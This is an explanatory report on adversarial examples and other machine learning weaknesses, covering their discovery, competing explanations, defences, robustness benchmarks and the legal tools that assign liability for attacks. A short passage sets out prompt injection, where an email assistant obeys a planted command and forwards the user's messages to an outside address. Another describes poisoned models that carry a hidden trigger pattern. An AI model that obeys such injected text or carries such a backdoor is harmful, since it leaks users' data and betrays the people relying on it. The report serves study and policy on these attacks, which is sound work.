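# How the law treats adversarial examples and other weaknesses of machine learning models

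## What adversarial examples are and how law can reach them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make such a model give a wrong output, often by a change too small for people to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in one photograph but gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to people. The same weakness affects malware detectors, speech recognition and software that processes text, and it has no general remedy. Companies and public bodies still use these models to check identities, filter email and sort job applicants. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to decide who must guard against such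 attacks and who pays when one succeeds.

### The discovery of 2013

Two research groups independently found an effective attack method in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both groups calculated which small changes to an input would push the model's output furthest towards an error, made those changes, and repeated the process until the model failed.

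Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Neural networks are models built from layers of simple numerical units. For each image that a network classified correctly, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. They tested networks ranging from small ones for recognizing handwritten digits to AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and a network with about a billion learned settings. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labels randomly chosen photographs correctly, then labels every one of them "ostrich" after barely visible changes.

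Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every image in it. If that is right, a developer can test a model honestly on thousands of ordinary cases and see no sign of the problem.

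They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. They split 60,000 images of digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Examples made for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the second. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about 40%, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target model, which weakens any defence that relies on keeping the model secret.

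The other group worked on computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted certain keywords in a file's internal structure and had learned which counts suggest that a file is malicious. Because deleting keywords tends to break a PDF but adding them is easy, the researchers only added keywords. A linear detector, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and sums the results, almost always let the malicious file through after five to ten additions. The attacks worked nearly as well when the researchers knew less about the target and prepared them on a substitute detector, trained on 100 files labelled with the real detector's verdicts.

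In this second experiment, the changes didn't have to be invisible to people, because nobody looks at a PDF's keyword counts. The altered file only had to keep working as malware. The limits on what an attacker can change depend on the application, which matters when a legal text has to specify which alterations a product should withstand.

The underlying problem is older than 2013. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research field to 2004, when other researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. They call it a misconception that the field began with deep networks. This history has some legal relevance, because the older the literature is, the harder it is to claim that nobody could have foreseen an attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) likewise pointed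 out that linear classifiers share the flaw, which readers of the 2013 results had thought was particular to deep networks. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Measuring the weakness

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the definition that most work on images uses. Let x be an input and c* its correct class. The model computes a probability p(c | x) for each possible class c and answers with the class that scores highest. The attacker looks for an alteration δ such that

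argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This means that the model gives a wrong class the highest score for the altered input, and that the alteration is no larger than a limit ε.

The size of a change can be measured in several ways. Szegedy and colleagues used the ordinary geometric length of the change, while Biggio and colleagues, in the PDF experiment, counted the added keywords. Salvatore and colleagues use the largest change to any single number in the input, with a limit of ε = 8/255, the most common choice for one standard collection of small images. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The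 attacker may change every value in the picture at once, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

The limit of 8/255 is a convention that makes results comparable and often keeps the change invisible, but it does not cover everything a real attacker might do. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255 and leaves the rest unchanged, so a model could do well under that limit and still misread the sign.

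Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard image classifier that gets 94.78% of unaltered test images right but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can try every allowed alteration, so in practice researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may defeat the model on more inputs. A company that quotes a robust accuracy of 70% has therefore shown that known attacks defeat the model on at least 30% of the test inputs, but not that the other 70% are safe.

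### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack uses adversarial examples against a model already in use. It does not always require mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which, according to US federal prosecutors, a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In another case they describe, attackers cropped, masked and blurred images to try to get fraudulent web pages past a commercial detector.

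Poisoning happens earlier, while someone is still building or updating the model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Attackers once sent millions of emails to try to corrupt what Gmail's spam filter was learning, so that later malicious messages would get through. Model poisoning targets the model or its pre-trained components directly. A supplier might offer a ready-made image classifier that works normally until a particular pattern appears in the picture. The company that builds a product on it may have no practical way to find the hidden behaviour, because nobody can read a model's learned numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

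Attacks on confidentiality extract information from a model's answers without changing them. An attacker who can query a model trained on records from a study of a rare disease may be able to work out that a particular person's record was among them, and so learn that the person has the disease. Other attacks of this kind try to build a working copy of the model from its answers.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. An attacker puts text in that material, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email might open a message containing a command to forward other messages to an outside address. If the assistant follows the command, it leaks the user's correspondence even though the user did nothing wrong. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law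 firm Mishcon de Reya, names evasion, both forms of poisoning and confidentiality attacks, but not prompt injection.

### Model and system, coding error and learned property

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop convened by Georgetown and Stanford universities, distinguishes the AI model from the AI system. The model is only the set of numbers that training produces. The system is the whole product around it, including sensors, software that prepares the input, fixed rules and hardware. The detector of fraudulent web pages, for example, combined several models and sent the pages they were unsure about to human analysts. Researchers later identified 100 adversarial examples among some 4,600 of these pages. Those inputs had confused the models, but the system still had analysts to check them. If a legal duty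 applies to the system, whoever holds that duty can use such measures to comply, without having to make the model itself invulnerable.

The weakness also arises differently from a typical security flaw in ordinary software, which is a coding error. For example, a programmer forgets to limit the length of an input, and an attacker uses the surplus to overwrite memory. The developer can then correct the faulty line and send out an update. The PDF detector had no faulty line to correct, because its code counted keywords, applied the weights and compared the total with a threshold, as its designers intended. The weights were also reasonable given the data, since the keywords the attackers added do occur mainly in harmless files. The detector failed because it had learned a real pattern that an attacker could imitate.

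Musser and colleagues conclude from this that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Developers may therefore keep running systems with known weaknesses and work on limiting the damage. When an operator updates a model continuously, the model may also lose one weakness and gain another between versions, which makes any single flaw hard to identify.

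It is not always clear whether a weakness is a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues adopt a definition from software security under which a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The definition covers learned weaknesses because it does not require a coding error, but applying it requires knowing what the policy is. Someone who wears sunglasses in the street may defeat a face recognition camera without attacking anything, whereas the same sunglasses at a border gate look more like an evasion attack, even if the camera and model are identical.

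AI products can also have ordinary bugs. Vassilev and colleagues note that many AI systems are open both to attacks on what the model has learned and to conventional attacks on the platform that runs it. One product can contain a flaw that an update will fix and another that no update will, and the same legal rule may have to deal with both.

### The legal tools

Legal duties fall on people and organisations, and the available tools differ in whom they reach and at what moment.

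A statute can require protection before any harm occurs. The EU AI Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Recruitment tools are one example. The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

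Statutes of this kind tend to be general. The detail, such as which tests to run and what to record, is in technical standards, which standards bodies write and the companies that build and test products apply. Compliance is normally voluntary, but a standard gains legal force when a statute refers to it. Under EU law, for example, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. NIST's taxonomy has no such status and is offered only as voluntary guidance.

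Product security law covers how manufacturers of connected devices and software design their products and look after them once they are on sale, including how they respond to reported weaknesses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the leading example.

Negligence law applies after harm occurs. A court decides whether a person or company that owed others a duty of care failed to take reasonable precautions, and the defendant can be a user of AI as well as its maker. For example, a warehouse operator might learn that a printed pattern on clothing prevents its camera-guided robot from detecting people, but keep it running. If the robot then injured a worker wearing the pattern, a court would examine the operator's decision to keep using the robot.

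Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of the robot must compensate the injured worker if the robot was defective, however careful the manufacturer was. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When nobody knows how to remove a weakness, the dispute is about how much safety people are entitled to expect.

Under consumer protection law, a company that advertises a face recognition lock as impossible to fool, without evidence, may be liable for that claim even if no one has tried to fool the lock.

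Criminal law targets the attacker. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law of 1984 that Congress has since widened. It fits adversarial examples awkwardly, because a person who submits a doctored PDF or puts on a wig does not break into a computer in the usual sense. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) also warns that anyone who tests the security of a system in operation risks violating the Act, which would include researchers looking for weaknesses in order to report them. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe nevertheless saw no need, for the time being, to amend anti-hacking law for attacks on AI. They asked US agencies with authority over cybersecurity to explain how weaknesses in AI fit into the rules they already enforce.

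## Why trained models can be fooled by small changes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, but none is generally accepted. The disagreement matters legally because the explanations differ on whether developers could remove the weakness and what they would have to give up to do so.

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each class.

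### Small changes that add up

Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors gave the simplest explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier gets its score by adding up weighted inputs, as the linear PDF detector did. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each number by at most ε. The best attack lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, each by the full ε. With n input numbers and an average weight size of m, the score then moves by

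ε × m × n.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat" when its score is above zero and "dog" when it is below, and a CIFAR-10 picture scores +0.5. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing one pixel value moves the score by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes move the score in the same direction, so together they move it by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. The score drops to −0.46 and the label becomes "dog".

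This also explains why random noise does so little harm. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights that all have a size of 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.017. Larger pictures make the attack stronger. A 64 by 64 pixel picture has four times as many values, so with weights of the same size the attacker can move the score by almost 3.9.

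Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these make networks easier to train. To test whether this near-linearity was enough to make networks vulnerable, Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked them as if they were linear. They calculated once, for each input number, which direction would increase the error, and moved every number by a fixed amount, ε, in that direction. They tested this on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, which is fairly large but left the digits readable. The single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

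Under the linear account, an example made for one model fools another because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

On this view, a fix is possible in principle because a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but that function is hard to find by training. The researchers tried a type of network that responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, so a system built around it could have rejected them. However, such networks cope badly with ordinary variation, and the more elaborate versions that resisted attack performed poorly even on their training data.

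Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear account doesn't explain why attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, work better than attacks that take only one. In a truly linear model the best direction never changes, so recalculating it wouldn't help.

### Errors that are rare but close by

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the space of inputs instead of the design of the model. They invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on.

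They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet when they searched along the inner sphere from randomly chosen points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is a peculiarity of high-dimensional spheres: almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws the equator. Imagine that a model's errors form a cap around the north pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. A cap that covers even 1% of the surface must reach nearly to the equator, and so nearly to most of the other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point to the nearest error can't exceed roughly

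Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of points that the model gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% the numerator is about 2.33. The limit is therefore about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. It applies to every possible model, and the 60 networks that the researchers trained, in three designs, all came close to it.

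On this task, then, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. With an unlimited supply of training points, a network whose structure suited the task learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. The analysis also rules out, for this task, a filter that recognizes tampered inputs by some distinctive feature, because nearly all errors lie close to correctly classified points and the adversarial ones are no different from the rest.

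It is less clear how much of this carries over to real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network that got 0.7% of the images wrong had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So geometry alone would have allowed errors about five times as far away as the network's.

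Other researchers have proved more general theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier if each class of pictures is spread fairly smoothly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked that assumption on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images. They found that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. When they put their measurements into one of the theorems, the minimum probability of an adversarial example came out below zero, so the theorem did not show that adversarial examples were inevitable for these pictures.

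Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that attacks get easier as pictures get larger. They trained 192 networks, many of them with defences, on the same pictures at four resolutions, and attacked the most robust network at each. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the way networks are built. In either case, a manufacturer that switches to a higher-resolution camera and retrains its model may make the model both more accurate and easier to attack.

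### Patterns that people do not use

Training rewards a network only for correct answers, so the network will pick up any pattern that helps, including patterns too faint for people to notice (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019).

They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average:

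E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after the attacker makes the worst permitted alteration δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. An attacker can reverse such features to change a network's output while a person still sees the same picture.

To show that non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking exactly like a dog. To a person, almost the whole collection would seem mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on normal pictures with correct labels.

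The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection. The labels were almost unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, and these must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In a harder version, the researchers gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

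This result suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data, as with the PDF detector that had learned which keywords are common in harmless files. It also gives another reason why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns. A fix would have to stop networks from using patterns that people ignore, and ordinary training does not discourage their use.

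Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%. But they showed that non-robust features are only part of the explanation. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether examples made to fool the original also affected the copies. An attack that exploits a real pattern in the data should affect the copies too. If the copies hardly react, the attack has found a quirk of the original network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

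With a limit of 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples barely affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Adversarial bugs therefore matter most for very small changes, while attackers who can make larger changes mostly exploit features. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but left the network's features as easy to manipulate as before.

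### The disputed cost in accuracy

If networks get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, making them robust should cost accuracy. The most common way to do it is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct answers. Crawford and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
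|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 61.6% |

The error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 5.9% to 12.2%. This trade-off is unattractive to a company because its customers would notice the extra errors every day, while an attack might never happen.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial training to handwritten digits, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In the two-spheres task, accuracy and robustness can only rise together. Ilyas and colleagues describe one mathematical setting in which robust training prevents a model from becoming as accurate as possible. They also describe a very similar setting in which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only robust training produces such a model.

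Recognizing digits is easy and the spheres are artificial, so the CIFAR-10 figures are probably a better guide to what a developer would face. But they come from one training method and don't establish a limit for all methods, which matters for any rule that requires both accuracy and resistance to attack.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests why the loss might be unavoidable. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer of 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, and the network learns thresholds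 that suppress the interference between them.

An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, then each adds only 0.01 to the target. Together they add 0.5, which may pass the threshold. This is much the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer in the training data increased superposition. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability at one particular arrangement of the features. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

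The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them or measure it directly. The researchers used a second network to break down the internal activity of ResNet18, an image classifier, into separate features, testing both ordinary and adversarially trained versions. This worked better for the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of the network as unaltered pictures did. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make a real network robust, and the researchers accept that there may be other causes.

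If superposition is the main cause, they argue, the trade-off is fundamental. Superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, and a robust network would have to give that up. Developers would then presumably need far larger models or models that recognize fewer things.

### Classes that fill almost the whole space

Salvatore and colleagues proposed another explanation in March 2026. They examined the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For the class "cat", the set contains every combination of 3,072 pixel values x for which p(cat | x) > 0.9. Most of these combinations are not photographs of anything.

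To collect examples from this set, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network's confidence passed 90%. They did this up to a million times and then measured in how many directions the resulting pictures varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of dimensions and each λ is the amount of variation along one of D perpendicular directions. If the pictures vary equally in all directions, the result is D. If they vary in only one, it is 1.

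For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 0%, the set of images it confidently assigned to a single class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The estimate for real photographs of a single class was about 10. A second method, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. So the images that the network confidently classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, while real photographs of cats extend in very few. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers call this mismatch "exponential misalignment".

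A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to every point in the space. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. In the CIFAR-10 space, the first term is 510 for an ellipsoid of 10 dimensions and only 2 for one of 3,060. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for those that used all 3,072. Two random points in the same space have an expected squared distance of 512. If a network's classes are like the larger ellipsoids, a photograph of a dog lies close to the "cat" set, the "truck" set and all the others, and a small change is enough to move it into one of them.

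It follows that more robust networks should have classes of lower dimension, and that those classes should lie further from a random point. The researchers tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with widely varying robust accuracy and found both patterns, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce dimension. The squared distance rose from near zero for the classes with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of around 250, about 25 times that of real photographs.

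Samples from most networks look like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognizable animals, and only for their lowest-dimensional classes. In one network these were horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The mismatch also appears in larger pictures. In a standard classifier of photographs with 150,528 values each, the classes had more than 130,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, the figure was more than 135,000. It was about the same when the researchers replaced a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a string of random letters.

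A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness, since adversarial training might lower dimension and increase robustness separately. The sampling method also links dimension to robustness. If a small change to the starting noise makes a network 90% confident, the finished sample is still nearly identical to that noise, and noise varies in every direction. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how close the set is to any starting point.

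If the account is right, a fix requires networks whose classes have about as few dimensions as the pictures people would accept. The account is more hopeful than the inevitability theorems because the dimension of a network's classes depends on training, while a developer can't do much about the number of values in a picture. Salvatore and colleagues don't provide a training method that brings the dimension down to the human level, and they don't prove that doing so would be enough.

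### Where the accounts conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether adversarial examples come from a model's mistakes or from what it has learned correctly. In the spheres task, they come from a small remaining error rate, so better learning removes them. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the right answer, so better ordinary learning may strengthen them. Salvatore and colleagues reject this as a full explanation because, they argue, if non-robust features were the only cause, robust networks would just ignore certain features. They found instead that the entire set of pictures assigned to a class shrinks to fewer dimensions.

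Some of the other differences may be smaller than they look. The linear and superposition accounts both rely on many small effects that add up, and the work on adversarial bugs shows that a single network can have more than one weakness. It is quite possible that several of the accounts are partly right. If so, a measure aimed at one cause would leave the others in place.

None of these accounts proves that a robust classifier of real pictures is impossible, and human vision suggests that one is possible, since the changes that fool networks don't fool people. A manufacturer sued over an attack would therefore struggle to argue that science has shown the weakness to be inevitable. The injured person, however, would struggle to identify a repair that the manufacturer could have used, because none of the accounts has yet led to one and most proposed defences have failed under closer testing.

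## Why defences have not held and what tests can show

Developers protect models from adversarial examples mainly through adversarial training, detection of suspicious inputs and certified robustness. Adversarial training helps but offers no guarantee, and attackers can fool detectors. Certified robustness proves that a model's answer will stay the same, but only for small changes to a particular input. Language models are vulnerable to a related attack called prompt injection. Developers made it much less likely to succeed during 2026 but have found no way to rule it out.

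### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's settings, θ, to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst permitted version of each example:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is when the input is x + δ and the correct answer is y. The developer's software first searches for an alteration δ, no larger than ε, that makes the error large. It then adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered example. It must repeat both steps many times because each adjustment can create new weak points.

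Developers can't be sure of finding the worst alteration for a large network, so they train on the worst one that a particular attack finds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks to recognize items of clothing. He ran a 20-step attack on each training picture and gave original and altered pictures equal weight. Each step adds computation, so the method requires much more than ordinary training does. Its supporters have argued that the standard multi-step attack comes close to the worst case, because runs from different random starting points end with similarly large errors. Even if they are right, this holds only for the type of change used in training.

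*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes most defences as responses to particular attacks. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed attacks that took several steps. Other researchers responded with defensive distillation, which attackers also defeated. The attacker has the advantage because one unprotected route is enough.

The method still brings a large improvement, as Crawford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but a better attack could undo part of that improvement.

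### Detection

A detector leaves the model as it is and checks each input before the system acts on it. If an input looks suspicious, the system can reject it or send it to a person, as the detector of fraudulent web pages did. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that an input is safe. Many detectors are trained models, so an attacker who knows about one can look for an input that fools both models.

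False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company checks a million pictures a day, of which ten are adversarial. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures would stop nine attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The company would have to pay people to review them, turn away honest customers or make the detector less sensitive.

### What a robustness score can show

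Researchers compare defences for image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 pictures, allows changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value and runs AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that needs no tuning for each model. The field needed a common test because some defences had only hidden the information that attack software uses to find a harmful change, so the attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Durgule notes that many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower under AutoAttack.

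Scores have since risen slowly. RobustBench's documentation gives 59.53% for a network from 2019. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a web page that collects benchmark results, listed these scores in 2026 for the same test:

| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.7% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.1% |

The page lists only three results, so we can't tell from it which network now leads. The top network listed fails on almost three in ten pictures, even though the pictures are tiny and there are only ten classes.

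Even 71.1% is only an upper bound, because a new attack can lower a score but never raise it. Suppose a tester runs a set of attacks against a classifier on 1,000 images. The attacks succeed on 300, so the model scores 70%. A year later, someone publishes a better attack that succeeds on 200 more, and the same unchanged model scores 50%.

This creates a problem for any rule that relies on a pass mark. If the law required 60%, the classifier in this example would have complied one year and not the next. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the list of attacks in advance. Manufacturers would then know which attacks their products would be tested against, but they could also tune their products to those attacks, and the score would gradually stop reflecting what a real attacker could do. Requiring tests with the best attacks known at the time would make the score more meaningful, but a manufacturer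 could suddenly fall out of compliance because of someone else's research.

A pass mark also gives companies a reason to test weakly, because a product scores higher when its maker attacks it with less effort. The rule would therefore have to specify how much the testers know about the product and how much time and computing power they get. RobustBench's maintainers deal with part of this problem by accepting stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, from anyone.

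Failing a test is stronger evidence of weakness than passing one is of security. A tester who has altered 500 images so that a model misclassifies them can hand them over, and anyone with access to the model can confirm the errors. A regulator could reasonably treat a failure as proof of a weakness, but should treat a pass as a record of what the testers had tried by that date.

### How certified robustness works

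Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a particular input, the method calculates a distance r and shows that no alteration smaller than r can change the model's answer. "Certified" refers to this calculation and doesn't mean, as a lawyer might assume, that an inspection body has approved the product.

The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer wins. If it wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture can't overturn the vote, because the noisy copies of the changed picture would be much like the noisy copies of the original. Cullen and colleagues give the distance as

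r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and the vote is 90% to 10%, r is about 0.32.

This distance is the ordinary geometric length of the change. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale produces a length of 0.32, while the usual limit of 8/255 allows about 1.74. The certificate in this example so covers only a small part of the changes RobustBench allows. Stronger noise would increase r if the vote stayed the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. Because the software estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not certainty.

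Interval bound propagation tracks, without sampling, the range of values each part of the network could produce under any permitted alteration. For example, if one unit calculates 2a − 3b, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. The software calculates these ranges layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the model's chosen class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted alteration can change the answer.

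These ranges are conservative, so the method may fail to certify a safe input. It also requires special training and works only with certain network designs. It takes too much time and memory to be practical for complex models or large inputs. Another approach builds a gap between the classes, and the model gives no answer for inputs that fall inside it. This approach can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but its certificates often cover smaller changes.

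Certificates provide a lower bound on robust accuracy for test images with known labels, which attacks cannot provide. Suppose the classifier that fell to 50% gets 400 of the 1,000 images right, and certificates show that no permitted alteration can change those answers. Its robust accuracy on the test images is then between 40% and 50%, and no future attack using permitted alterations can push its accuracy below 40%. A pass mark based on the lower figure would not depend on the testers' skill, but its usefulness would still depend on whether the permitted alterations resemble those that real attackers use.

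### Why a certificate does not yet mean security

The main objection from Cullen and colleagues is that certificates can mislead after testing, when a system receives inputs whose correct labels nobody knows. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, but it does not show that the present answer is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture and the model is confidently wrong about it, the method can certify the wrong answer. For example, a bank's face recognition system might match a doctored photograph to a customer's account and then certify that small further changes would not affect the match.

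They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer with a score of 0.75. It can certify every input, yet it is useless. If the noise is 0.25 and the runner-up answer scores 0.25, the formula above would give each certificate a distance of about 0.17.

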